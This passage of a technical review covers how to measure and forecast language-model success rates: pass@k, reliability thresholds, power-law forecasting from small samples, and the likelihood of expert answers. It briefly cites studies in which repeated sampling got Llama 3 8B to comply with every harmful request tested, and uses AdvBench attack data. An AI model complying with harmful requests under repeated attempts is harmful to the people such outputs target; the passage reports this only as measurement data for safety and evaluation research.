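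Unfinished and badly formatted responses cause the opposite error. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a typical evaluation protocol in which empty, malformed and cut-off responses all score zero and count toward the total. This avoids discarding inconvenient failures, but the score doesn't distinguish between a model that can't do the task and one that ran out of space.

The token limit can greatly affect the measured success rate. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models on the 30 English AIME problems of 2026. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, 84 to 90 percent of responses reached the limit. With a limit of about 64,000, only 9 to 18 percent did, and pass@64 rose from 40.0 to 96.7 percent. Drawing more samples under the shorter limit would have been a poor way to discover this, because most responses would still have ended before the answer.

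Format errors can also make an ability look rare. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time but puts the answer where the scoring program reads it in only one of 50 solutions. The measured p(x) is 0.01, so pass@1 is 1 percent and pass@256 is about 92 percent. Training may then raise pass@1 sharply just by teaching the format, as Lyu found for one 7-billion-parameter model. A claim about what the model can solve therefore requires testing other scoring rules as well as those of the planned training run.

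### Setting a reliability threshold

Raising k gives more and more credit for rare successes. Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that instead sets a minimum success rate:

Cover@τ = the share of problems with p(x) ≥ τ.

On the four prompts, Cover@0.001 is 75 percent, Cover@0.05 is 50 percent, Cover@0.2 is 25 percent and Cover@0.8 is zero. Raising the threshold excludes problems the model solves only occasionally. A developer who trains with groups of eight might choose τ = 0.083, the success probability at which a group has an even chance of at least one success.

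Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

This follows because the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.05 carry 99.4 percent of the weight, so pass@100 barely reflects whether the model solves a problem reliably.

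They compare a model that solves each problem on half of its attempts with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. The first has a pass@10 of 99.9 percent and a Cover@0.8 of zero, while the second scores 50 percent on both.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods and tested it on mathematics problems that differed from those used in training. The table gives averages over five tasks, in percent:

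| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.34 | 14.94 | 1.10 |
| GRPO | 17.86 | 22.66 | 11.98 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.02 | 20.94 | 11.94 |
| GSPO | 18.00 | 20.26 | 15.36 |
| PPO | 18.38 | 22.66 | 13.68 |
| KL-Cov | 28.34 | 33.58 | 23.34 |

KL-Cov, which penalizes updates to the tokens most responsible for narrowing the model's output, scores best on every measure, but the order of the other methods changes from one measure to another. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with the probability of the whole response rather than of each token, comes last among the trained models at τ = 0.2 and second at τ = 0.8. GRPO, GSPO and PPO (an older algorithm) are within about half a point of one another on pass@1, so their order on that measure means little. The gap of more than 3 points between GSPO and GRPO at τ = 0.8 is more informative.

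The leading method also changed in a separate test on integration problems. GRPO led on pass@1 and at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.8 it scored 48.67 percent, behind KL-Cov at 56.33 percent and PPO at 55.67 percent.

Cover@τ at a moderate threshold is also easier to estimate than the probability of a rare success. Ye notes that a moderate number of samples can give close bounds on the share of problems with p(x) of at least 0.5. At very low thresholds, zero counts become a problem again. Cover@τ also excludes correct guesses only if τ is well above the rate at which guessing succeeds.

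### Changes in diversity that pass@k does not register

For a given prompt, pass@k depends only on p(x), the probability that a single sample is correct. A model that writes the same correct solution half the time has the same pass@k as one that spreads that half over a thousand different correct solutions. A stable pass@k at large k therefore doesn't show that training has kept the model's alternative solutions, though researchers sometimes take it as evidence of this.

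In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school math problems using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples eight responses to each problem and trains the model to imitate the shortest correct one. They ran each method three times and then drew 32 responses to each of 100 new problems.

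The methods changed diversity in opposite directions in every run. GRPO reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.30 on average, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning increased it by 0.56. Two measures of entropy, which describe how widely the model spreads its probability over next tokens and over final answers, moved the same way. Yet the two methods had almost the same pass@k for larger k:

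| Method | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.634 | 0.914 | 0.969 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.571 | 0.910 | 0.972 |

Part of the difference in diversity comes from accuracy. Each problem has only one correct answer, so a more accurate model has fewer chances to give different answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong responses, GRPO's answers were only 2 to 3 percent less varied. The stronger evidence comes from correct responses alone, where the share of distinct three-word sequences was about 15 percent lower for GRPO, and about 14 percent lower after the researchers cut all responses to the same length. These comparisons use only two of the three runs, because a logging error overwrote the other run's responses.

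The pass@k values could also be similar because the benchmark is too easy, since both methods solve more than 90 percent of problems within eight samples. On 100 harder problems, where pass@16 stayed below 67 percent, GRPO was detectably ahead only at k = 1 and k = 2. The methods could still differ at larger k. On the easier problems, the test could have missed a difference of 2 to 3 points at k = 8 or k = 32. The results also come from one small model, so they don't establish that GRPO generally reduces diversity. To find out whether training has preserved different ways of answering, a developer has to compare the responses themselves, for example by measuring how varied the correct ones are.

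## Can results at large sample counts be predicted from small ones?

The standard estimator of pass@k requires at least k samples per prompt. Measuring pass@10,000 on 128 prompts therefore takes 1.28 million responses, while a forecast from 100 samples per prompt would take 12,800. Kazdan and colleagues point out that RLVR on hard problems requires batches large enough to contain some successes, so such forecasts could also help developers plan training.

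The hope that forecasting might work rests on a regularity in older data. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 responses to each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks, and pass@k kept rising almost everywhere. On a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, the small base model Pythia-160M had a pass@1 of 0.27 percent and a pass@10,000 of 57 percent. Many of the curves came close to

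pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. This makes −ln(pass@k) a power law in k: multiplying k by a fixed factor always divides it by a fixed factor. Once pass@k is near 1, −ln(pass@k) is almost the same as the share of attempts at the benchmark that still fail after k samples, so that share follows the power law too.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list the constants for seven Pythia models on MATH. The exponent b rises from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, so halving −ln(pass@k) takes about 36 times as many samples for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

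The fit is only approximate. For Pythia-160M, the published constants give 61 percent at k = 10,000, which is close to the measured 57 percent, but they give 0.14 percent at k = 1, which is half the measured value. Brown and colleagues also found that some curves for formal mathematical proofs do not follow the formula closely.

### Where the power law comes from

For a single prompt, the chance that every sample fails falls exponentially with the number of samples, not as a power law. If p(x) = 0.05, every additional 100 samples divide that chance by about 170. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential decline on individual MATH problems and then asked why the average over problems falls so much more slowly.

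The answer depends on how success probabilities vary across prompts. After k samples, most remaining failures come from prompts with p(x) around 1/k or lower. As k grows, the remaining unsolved prompts get harder, so the average improves more slowly.

In the running example, the average failure rate across the four prompts is 86 percent at k = 1, 48 percent at k = 100 and 23 percent at k = 10,000. Each hundredfold increase in k roughly halves the rate, much as it would under a power law. At k = 1,000,000, however, the rate is only about 0.001 percent, because no prompt is harder than the fourth.

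A power law can continue indefinitely only if some prompts have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that average failure falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The share of prompts with a success probability below a small threshold t is then proportional to t^b, which is k^(−b) when t = 1/k.

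The Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, makes the calculation explicit. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Multiplying this density by the failure probability (1 − p)^k only adds k to the second exponent, so the average has an exact formula:

E[(1 − p)^k] = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)].

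Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large k the second ratio approaches k^(−α), which leaves

E[(1 − p)^k] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

The exponent is α, the parameter that controls how many prompts have success probabilities near zero. With α = β = 0.5, the first ratio is 1/√π and the unsolved share is about 1/√(πk), or 5.6 percent at k = 100 and 0.56 percent at k = 10,000. The average success probability here is 0.5, and if every prompt had that probability, the unsolved share at k = 100 would be about 10⁻³⁰.

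*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law by assuming that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues add a case where no power law is expected and none appears. When people repeatedly tried to make Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests, every request succeeded within the sampling budget. Because no request had a very small success probability, the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

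Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks have the right spread partly because their designers choose problems of varied difficulty and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking patterns. A developer's own prompts may have a different spread.

### Why extending a straight line fails

Kazdan and colleagues identify several problems with an obvious way to forecast, which is to compute pass@k for every k up to the number of samples, plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line by least squares and extend it.

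Ordinary least squares treats the points as independent, but they all come from the same success counts. If a prompt has 3 successes in 200 samples, that count determines its estimates of pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. A hundred points on the plot therefore contain far less information than a hundred separate measurements.

The method also assumes that all points are equally precise, since ordinary least squares gives them the same weight. For one prompt with n samples and a per-sample success probability of p, the variance of the pass@1 estimate is p(1 − p)/n, while the variance of the pass@n estimate is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n). With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the standard errors are about 0.01 and 0.48.

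Even perfectly precise points can mislead, because a power law usually holds only at large k. Suppose the average failure rate is

0.8/k + 0.05/k^0.2.

The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A line through the points at k = 1 and k = 10 has a slope of −0.88 and predicts a failure rate of 0.025 percent at k = 10,000. The true rate is 0.8 percent, 32 times as high. Some benchmarks may not follow a power law at any k.

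### Fitting the spread of success probabilities

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed first estimating the distribution of p(x), then calculating pass@k from it. To handle prompts with no observed successes, whose p(x) could be any of many small values, they divided the range of possible rates into bins and chose a distribution that matches the share of prompts in each. On synthetic data, this method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line.

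Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning puts too much weight near zero, which makes forecasts of pass@k too low. Their own method avoids bins by working with the success counts directly:

1. Sample bᵢ responses to each prompt i and count the successes, sᵢ.
2. Assume that the prompts' success probabilities come from one Beta distribution. The chance of sᵢ successes is then C(bᵢ, sᵢ) × B(sᵢ + α, bᵢ − sᵢ + β) / B(α, β), where B(u, v) = Γ(u)Γ(v)/Γ(u + v).
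3. Multiply these chances over all prompts and find the α and β that make the product largest.
4. Put α and β into the exact formula for average failure and subtract the result from 1.

The distribution in step 2 is called the beta-binomial. It accounts for prompts with no successes without giving any of them a probability of zero. If α = β = 0.5, about 18 percent of prompts will show no success in 10 samples. Treating those prompts as impossible would cap the forecast at about 82 percent, but the fitted distribution gives a pass@10,000 of 99.4 percent.

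The method also allows different numbers of samples for different prompts, which Kazdan and colleagues use for dynamic sampling. Before each new sample, their algorithm finds the prompts with the fewest successes so far and picks one of those with the fewest attempts. An easy prompt soon produces a success, and the algorithm then doesn't sample it again until every other prompt has as many successes.

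Suppose 99 prompts have success probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, and one has a probability of 0.0001. With a budget of 10,000 samples, equal sampling gives each prompt 100. Dynamic sampling needs about 5 samples to get a first success on each easy prompt, which leaves up to about 9,450 for the hard one. The gain is much smaller in the running example because two of its four prompts are hard. With a budget of 400 samples, the third and fourth prompts get about 190 each instead of 100.

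A calculation by Kazdan and colleagues supports the general idea behind dynamic sampling. If each prompt's success probability p were known, sampling prompts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)) would minimize the variance of a simple plug-in forecast of pass@k. This expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000, which is close to where pass@k is most sensitive to p. Dynamic sampling only roughly follows this allocation, since it keeps sampling a prompt that never succeeds.

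### How accurate the forecasts are

In one synthetic test, Kazdan and colleagues drew success probabilities for 64 prompts evenly between 0 and 1 and forecast pass@1,000 from only 256 samples in total. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors, in percentage points:

| Fitting method | Equal sampling | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned Beta (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 17.4 | 5.1 |
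| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The conditions were favorable, because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution, with α = β = 1.

For real data, the researchers used stored results for competitive programming, MATH and the harmful requests in AdvBench. The data contain 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 prompts, with three to six models per benchmark. The researchers used each method to forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from a small part of the data, about 1 to 100 samples per prompt. They then compared the forecasts with pass@k calculated from all 10,000 attempts.

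The beta-binomial fit with dynamic sampling came closest to the ground truth across models and benchmarks. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth that of the older methods, so its typical error was about a third as large. The binned method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

The straight line did worst, often predicting success rates above 100 percent. This is partly because the regression that Kazdan and colleagues describe makes ln(pass@k) linear in ln(k), which allows predictions above 100 percent. The formula of Brown and colleagues can't exceed 100 percent, so this comparison doesn't show how well that formula would forecast.

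The comparison also changed both the fit and the sampling at once. Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of dynamic sampling from the effect of the new fit on the real data, so the evidence for dynamic sampling comes mainly from synthetic tests.

A later study, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), applied a beta-binomial correction to forecasts of success under different token limits. With ten samples per question, the correction brought predicted pass@10 closer to the measured value at every limit reported. This supports allowing for differences between questions, but it does not test extrapolation, because k was no larger than the sample count.

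### What small samples leave undetermined

Predicting pass@k for k larger than the number of samples per prompt always requires an assumption about how success probabilities vary across prompts. If each prompt is sampled once and half of the samples succeed, every prompt might have p(x) = 0.5, which gives a pass@2 of 75 percent, or half the prompts might always succeed and the rest never, which gives 50 percent. Testing more prompts cannot distinguish these cases, because both produce the same data. Fitting a beta-binomial cannot distinguish them either, since one sample per prompt determines only the ratio of α to β.

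Singh and Singh show more generally that the success counts from n samples per prompt determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. They construct two distributions that produce identical counts at n = 64, although the failure rate eventually falls as a power law under one and exponentially under the other.

They then calculated how much this matters for the 10,000-sample data that Brown and colleagues released. For each benchmark, they found every failure rate at k = 1,000 that would be compatible with the counts from 16 or 64 samples per prompt. The last column gives the rate implied by all 10,000 samples, and all figures are percentages:

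| Benchmark and model | Range from 16 samples | Range from 64 samples | From 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.09–16.8 | 6.6–6.8 | 6.7 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.003–7.6 | 3.1–3.2 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21–0.48 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 50–78 | 71 | 71 |

More samples per prompt make the range much narrower. But these ranges are calculated as if the developer knew the distribution of counts exactly, which would take an unlimited number of prompts. In simulated evaluations with as many prompts as the first benchmark and 16 samples per prompt, a deliberately conservative 95 percent interval typically ran from almost zero to 42 percent.

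Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial to the idealized 64-sample counts, after a small correction for prompts with no successes. The predicted failure rates were too high in three of the four cases. They were 8.7 percent instead of 6.6 and 4.3 percent instead of 3.0 for the two models on MATH, and 72 percent instead of 68 on CodeContests, the programming benchmark. The counts nearly determine the failure rate on MATH, so most of the error there must come from assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution.

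On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the forecast failure rate at k = 1,000 was 0.001 percent instead of 0.21 percent, about 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems has a success probability of 0.0013, and all the others are above 0.2. A Beta distribution that fits the easy problems gives almost no probability to such an outlier, yet this one problem accounts for practically all failures at k = 1,000. The forecast would falsely reassure a developer who cares about a few difficult prompts.

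### Prompts that may never succeed

A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so its forecast of pass@k always approaches 100 percent as k grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if a share π₀ of prompts has zero success probability, pass@k can only approach 1 − π₀. Real benchmarks contain prompts that behave this way. Brown and colleagues found that no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. They also traced one model's failure to reach 100 percent on GSM8K to a problem with a wrong official answer.

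Kazdan and colleagues tested a synthetic set in which half the prompts succeeded 30 percent of the time and the other half never did. With equal sampling, their forecasts of pass@1,000 were too high, because a few failures per prompt were also consistent with a small positive probability of success. Dynamic sampling corrected this quickly by taking most samples from the impossible prompts. They also tried a version of the forecasting model that allows some prompts to have a success probability of exactly zero. Its forecasts can level off below 100 percent, but researchers cannot distinguish zero from a sufficiently small probability using any finite number of failures.

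Treating every prompt without successes as impossible causes the opposite error. A model often fails a prompt with p(x) = 0.05 eight times in a row, but *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the prompt's pass@256 as 99.9998 percent.

The method of generating answers can also matter. In *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026), six attempts with a deterministic method solved 10 to 29 percent of the problems that models had failed in all six random samples. Any second set of attempts would solve some of these problems, since a prompt with p(x) = 0.05 has a 26 percent chance of at least one success in six fresh samples.

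### Attempts that influence one another

All of these forecasts assume that attempts at a prompt are independent and have the same probability of success. This seems roughly true for ordinary sampling. Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the variance between blocks of samples was 98.5 percent of what independent draws would produce.

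The assumption that attempts are independent fails when a model sees its earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its mistakes, repairs code after running it, or adapts an attack to previous refusals. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and each failure raises the next attempt's probability by 0.01. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43 percent, compared with 10 percent for independent attempts. If a model keeps repeating an earlier mistake, the forecast will be too high.

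Feedback within an attempt does not break this assumption. When Brown and colleagues tested a model on real software issues, each attempt was a long exchange with programming tools, but the attempts were independent, so each exchange counts as one sample. Preference training does break the assumption, because every weight update can change p(x). A pass@k forecast for the reference model therefore applies to repeated sampling from that model, not to the same number of samples spread over a training run.

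## Can the likelihood of an expert's answer replace sampling?

A developer can measure the probability of an expert's written answer to a prompt under the model without sampling, however small that probability is. The developer runs the model once on the prompt followed by the answer and records the probability of each token in the answer.

Suppose the expert's answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, so sampling would take about 70,000 responses on average to produce that text once. But the same model may show the desired behavior in other words 30 percent of the time, which the likelihood doesn't measure because it is the exact probability of only one acceptable text.

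### Totals and averages

The sequence log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is −11.2 for the 50-token answer. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token average, here −0.22. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average, or 1.25. The average alone is a poor measure of how likely an answer is. At −0.22 per token, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.33, and a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸.

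Held-out loss is the negative of the average per-token log-probability, computed over many answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of averaging. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each and another has 190 tokens with probability 0.9 each. Pooling all 200 tokens gives a loss of 0.13, which mostly reflects the long answer. Averaging within each answer first, then across answers, gives 0.40. Two developers who average differently can therefore report very different losses for the same model and answers.

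The answers have to be new to the model. If a benchmark's reference solutions were in the pretraining data, the model may assign them a high probability because it memorized them, yet still solve few new problems. The score also applies only to sampling at temperature 1 without cut-offs, so a developer who plans to train under other settings has to adjust the token probabilities to match.

### The gap between one answer and all successes

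If the judge accepts the expert's answer r, then P(r | x) is one of the terms in the sum that makes up p(x), so it can never exceed p(x). Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, give an exact expression for the gap. Let ν be the distribution of the model's own successful responses, which one would get by sampling from the model and discarding every failure. Each success y then has probability ν(y) = P(y | x)/p(x). The KL divergence from a distribution that always gives r to ν has only one term:

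KL(r ‖ ν) = ln[1/ν(r)] = ln[p(x)/P(r | x)].

In the example, this is ln(0.3/0.000014), or about 10 nats. About one in 21,000 of the model's successes would match the expert's answer word for word.

The identity doesn't provide a shortcut, because calculating the divergence requires p(x), the quantity the developer wants to know. But it helps to explain where the gap comes from. Suppose experts write acceptable answers with distribution E. Averaged over their answers, the gap is

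H(E) + KL(E ‖ ν),

where H(E) is the entropy of E, a measure of how varied the experts' answers are. The other term measures how much they differ from the model's successes. Even if the experts wrote exactly as the model does when it succeeds, the gap would still be H(E). With 21,000 equally likely ways to write a correct answer, that alone comes to 10 nats.

The gap can also make likelihood rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that has seen much more text in the expert's style might give the expert's answer a probability of 0.001, 70 times as high as the first model does, but show the desired behavior only 5 percent of the time. Likelihood would favor the second model, although samples drawn from the first during preference training would succeed six times as often.

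### Length, style and unfamiliar wording

An answer's total probability shrinks as the answer gets longer, so it can rank answers differently than the average probability per token does. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.12, while a 200-token answer with 0.95 per token has a total of 0.000035. Yet the model might succeed equally often on both prompts.

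Averaging over a long answer also makes changes in its decisive steps hard to detect. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on one crucial idea, and further pretraining raises the probability of the token that introduces it from 0.01 to 0.5. The model could then succeed 50 times as often, but its average loss per token changes by less than 0.008. A slight change in how well the model predicts punctuation could have the same effect.

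The likelihood of an expert's answer depends partly on its style, and experts rarely write as the model does. Wang and colleagues note that reference solutions from people or stronger models can differ substantially from what the model would write itself. If the desired behavior is admitting ignorance, an expert may write a careful, formal sentence where the model would write "I don't know". The formal phrasing lowers the answer's likelihood but doesn't affect how often the model admits ignorance.

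A single unfamiliar word can greatly reduce the likelihood of an expert's answer. If 49 tokens each have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.0001, the answer's probability is about 0.0000006, and that one token accounts for nearly two thirds of the negative log-probability. Replacing it with a common synonym of probability 0.5 would make the answer 5,000 times as likely if the other tokens' probabilities stayed the same. It is therefore worth checking the individual token probabilities before concluding that a behavior is rare.

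Some sampling can help separate wording from ability. Wang and colleagues give the model the beginning of a reference solution and let it continue. If the model often finishes correctly in its own words but gives the rest of the reference a tiny probability, that low probability mostly reflects wording. This gives little evidence of how often the model would find the beginning by itself.

Despite these problems, the likelihood of reference solutions can track success rates closely. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at several stages of pretraining. For 128 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH, they measured pass@k and the average likelihood of the benchmark's own solutions, then fitted

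−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K × [−ln(average likelihood)]^κ,

with separate constants ξ, K and κ for each k. On GSM8K, this curve fitted the data more tightly than one based on the amount of computation used in pretraining.

The researchers also used the smaller models to predict pass@k for the largest one. Predictions from likelihood were about as accurate overall as predictions from computation, with slightly lower errors at small k and slightly higher errors at large k. The likelihood fits were more stable: on GSM8K, the fitted constants barely changed even when the researchers used only models trained with about 100,000 times less computation than the target. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable only across a factor of about 100 in computation.

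Schaeffer and colleagues say it is not obvious why the likelihood of one solution should track the pass rate so well when there are probably exponentially many valid solutions. One possible reason is that all the models belong to the same family and were trained on the same data, so the gap between the probability of the reference solution and the total probability of all correct solutions may change smoothly as the models improve. A developer comparing models with different pretraining data couldn't assume this. The fit also describes averages over a whole benchmark, so it doesn't show that likelihood gives a good estimate of p(x) for a single prompt.

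### Averaging a short answer over sampled reasoning

Many tasks end in a short answer that experts would all write in much the same way, even if their reasoning differs. A developer can then let the model write its own reasoning and score only the final answer. Let z be the reasoning and a* the reference answer. The probability that the model ends with a* is

P(a* | x) = E_z[P(a* | x, z)],

where the average is over reasoning sampled from the model. To estimate it, the developer samples several chains of reasoning, stops each one just before the answer, inserts a* and reads off its probability. If four chains give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.02, the estimate is 0.26.

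*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as a training reward, in a method called VeriFree. If only one string counts as correct, its average equals the success probability exactly. The paper proves that the variance of VeriFree's gradient estimate is no higher than that of an estimate based on sampled answers, because calculating the probability removes the randomness of sampling the answer. The same reasoning applies to estimating p(x).

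How much this method helps depends on how much the right answer's probability varies between chains of reasoning. Suppose p(x) is 0.0001. If every chain gives the right answer a probability of 0.0001, a single chain is enough to measure p(x) exactly, whereas counting successes would take tens of thousands of samples. But if one chain in 10,000 makes the right answer nearly certain and the others rule it out, a developer who samples 100 chains will miss that one 99 percent of the time. Difficult reasoning problems are probably closer to the second case, where the method saves very little sampling.

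Equivalent answers remain a source of error. If the reference is 8/5, the model may write 1.6, so scoring only 8/5 again gives a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which limits the number of alternatives. When they added equivalent answers to the training data for a small model, its results improved slightly.

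Joining the reasoning to the answer also needs care, because tokens can span several characters. In the format Zhou and colleagues used, the model writes a tag in angle brackets before its answer, and the closing bracket can form different tokens depending on what follows. Inserting a different answer can therefore produce a token sequence the model would never have written. Zhou and colleagues avoided this mismatch by ending the reasoning just before the closing bracket. When they split the text after the bracket, training became unstable.

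During VeriFree training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the reference answer correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. This correlation may not hold between unrelated models, because the measurements all come from successive versions of one model and the training directly increased the probability of reference answers.

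The probabilities have to be averaged before any logarithm is taken. Suppose two chains give the reference answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001. The mean probability is 0.25, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.007. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show this effect in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained by RLVR on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. The average log-probability per answer token was −3.55 when they used one chain per problem and −2.38 when they averaged the answer's probability over 32 chains. Both figures underestimate the true value on average, because a finite sample can miss the chains that make the answer likely.

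Even for short answers, log-probability and success rate can disagree. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH in several ways and measured both. The perplexities use one sampled chain per problem, except for the model that answers without reasoning:

| Training | Sampled answers correct (%) | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 67.3 |
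| Imitation of answers, without reasoning | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Reward: log-probability of the answer | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Reward: probability of the answer | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Reward: whether the sampled answer is correct | 41.4 | 13.9 |

The model that imitates answers without reasoning has much better perplexity than the one trained on correctness, although it is right only a quarter as often. This is because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the right answer's probability. If a chain of reasoning goes wrong, raising that probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, but it improves the log-probability by 9.2. Imitation teaches the model to spread its probability over plausible answers, which avoids very low log-probabilities without making the model right more often.

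Averaging probabilities over reasoning does not work for long answers. Before training, the same Llama model gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of about −1.29. At that rate, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Training with this probability as the reward left the average log-probability almost unchanged, because the reward was always close to zero.

Rewarding the log-probability raised its average to −1.11, but imitation without reasoning reached the same value. The model's reasoning meanwhile shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the untrained model gave the reference answer a higher likelihood directly after the question than after its own reasoning, so dropping the reasoning improved the score. They couldn't automatically check the proofs, so these results don't show whether a higher likelihood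 went with better proofs. Preferred behaviors such as giving clear explanations also take many words and have no short final answer to score.

### A mean and a tail

Averaging over many expert answers partly cancels differences in wording, but the average loss does not measure coverage. Chen and colleagues point out that the KL divergence from target to model is the mean of the log-ratio ln[target(y | x)/model(y | x)], while the coverage profile Cov_N is the share of target answers for which that log-ratio is at least ln N. Held-out loss, summed over whole answers, equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which is the same for every model scored on the same answers. Comparing losses therefore ranks models by their mean log-ratio and gives no information about the tail, which Cov_N measures.

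Two models can have the same loss, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but different values of Cov_1,000. One model makes every expert answer 1.8 times less likely than the expert does and puts the rest of its probability on other text, so its Cov_1,000 is zero. The other makes one answer, which the expert gives 10 percent of the time, 1,000 times less likely and makes the alternative slightly more likely, so its Cov_1,000 is 0.1. Someone who wants that answer would have to draw about 10,000 samples from the second model to see it once.

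Chen and colleagues prove that the tail determines how well best-of-N can do. If Cov_M is at most one half, drawing

N ≥ 2M × ln(1/ε)

samples is enough to bring the success rate within Cov_M + ε of the target's, whatever the judge rewards. In the earlier example of an expert with three possible answers, Cov_1,000 was 0.1. With ε = 0.01, about 9,200 samples guarantee a success rate at most 11 percentage points below the expert's.

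The result in the other direction is a worst case. For any N, there is a judge for whom best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. This judge accepts only responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the target. In the example, the judge could accept only the expert's rarest answer. The expert would then succeed 10 percent of the time and best-of-1,000 only 1 percent. A more tolerant judge might accept many responses the expert never writes, so the model could succeed often despite a poor coverage profile.

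The target data can contain errors, but they weaken the guarantee. If only 10 percent of the example answers are correct and the model fails to cover 1 percent of all answers, that 1 percent could all be correct. The model would then miss a tenth of the correct answers.

### What a low loss guarantees

A small KL divergence does limit the tail. For N above e, Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e).

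With a KL divergence of 5 and N = 1,000, the bound is 5/5.9, or 0.85. This is nearly useless, since it guarantees only that the model misses no more than 85 percent of expert answers at that budget. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would require an N of about 10²². No better general formula is available, because some pairs of distributions come very close to the bound. For example, the model above that neglects one expert answer has a bound of 0.101 and an actual Cov_1,000 of 0.1.

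The bound is looser for long answers because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 5 nats over 500 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. At 20 nats, the bound exceeds 1 when N = 1,000, so it is uninformative.

The coverage profile can be much better than the bound suggests. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two possible responses. Suppose one occurs once in a thousand examples and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61 percent chance that the rare response never appears, in which case the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for every large N, because the model misses one response in a thousand.

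Their main theorem generalizes this. For the model that best fits n training examples, it states that, up to constant factors,

Cov_N ≤ A/(n × ln N) + B/n,

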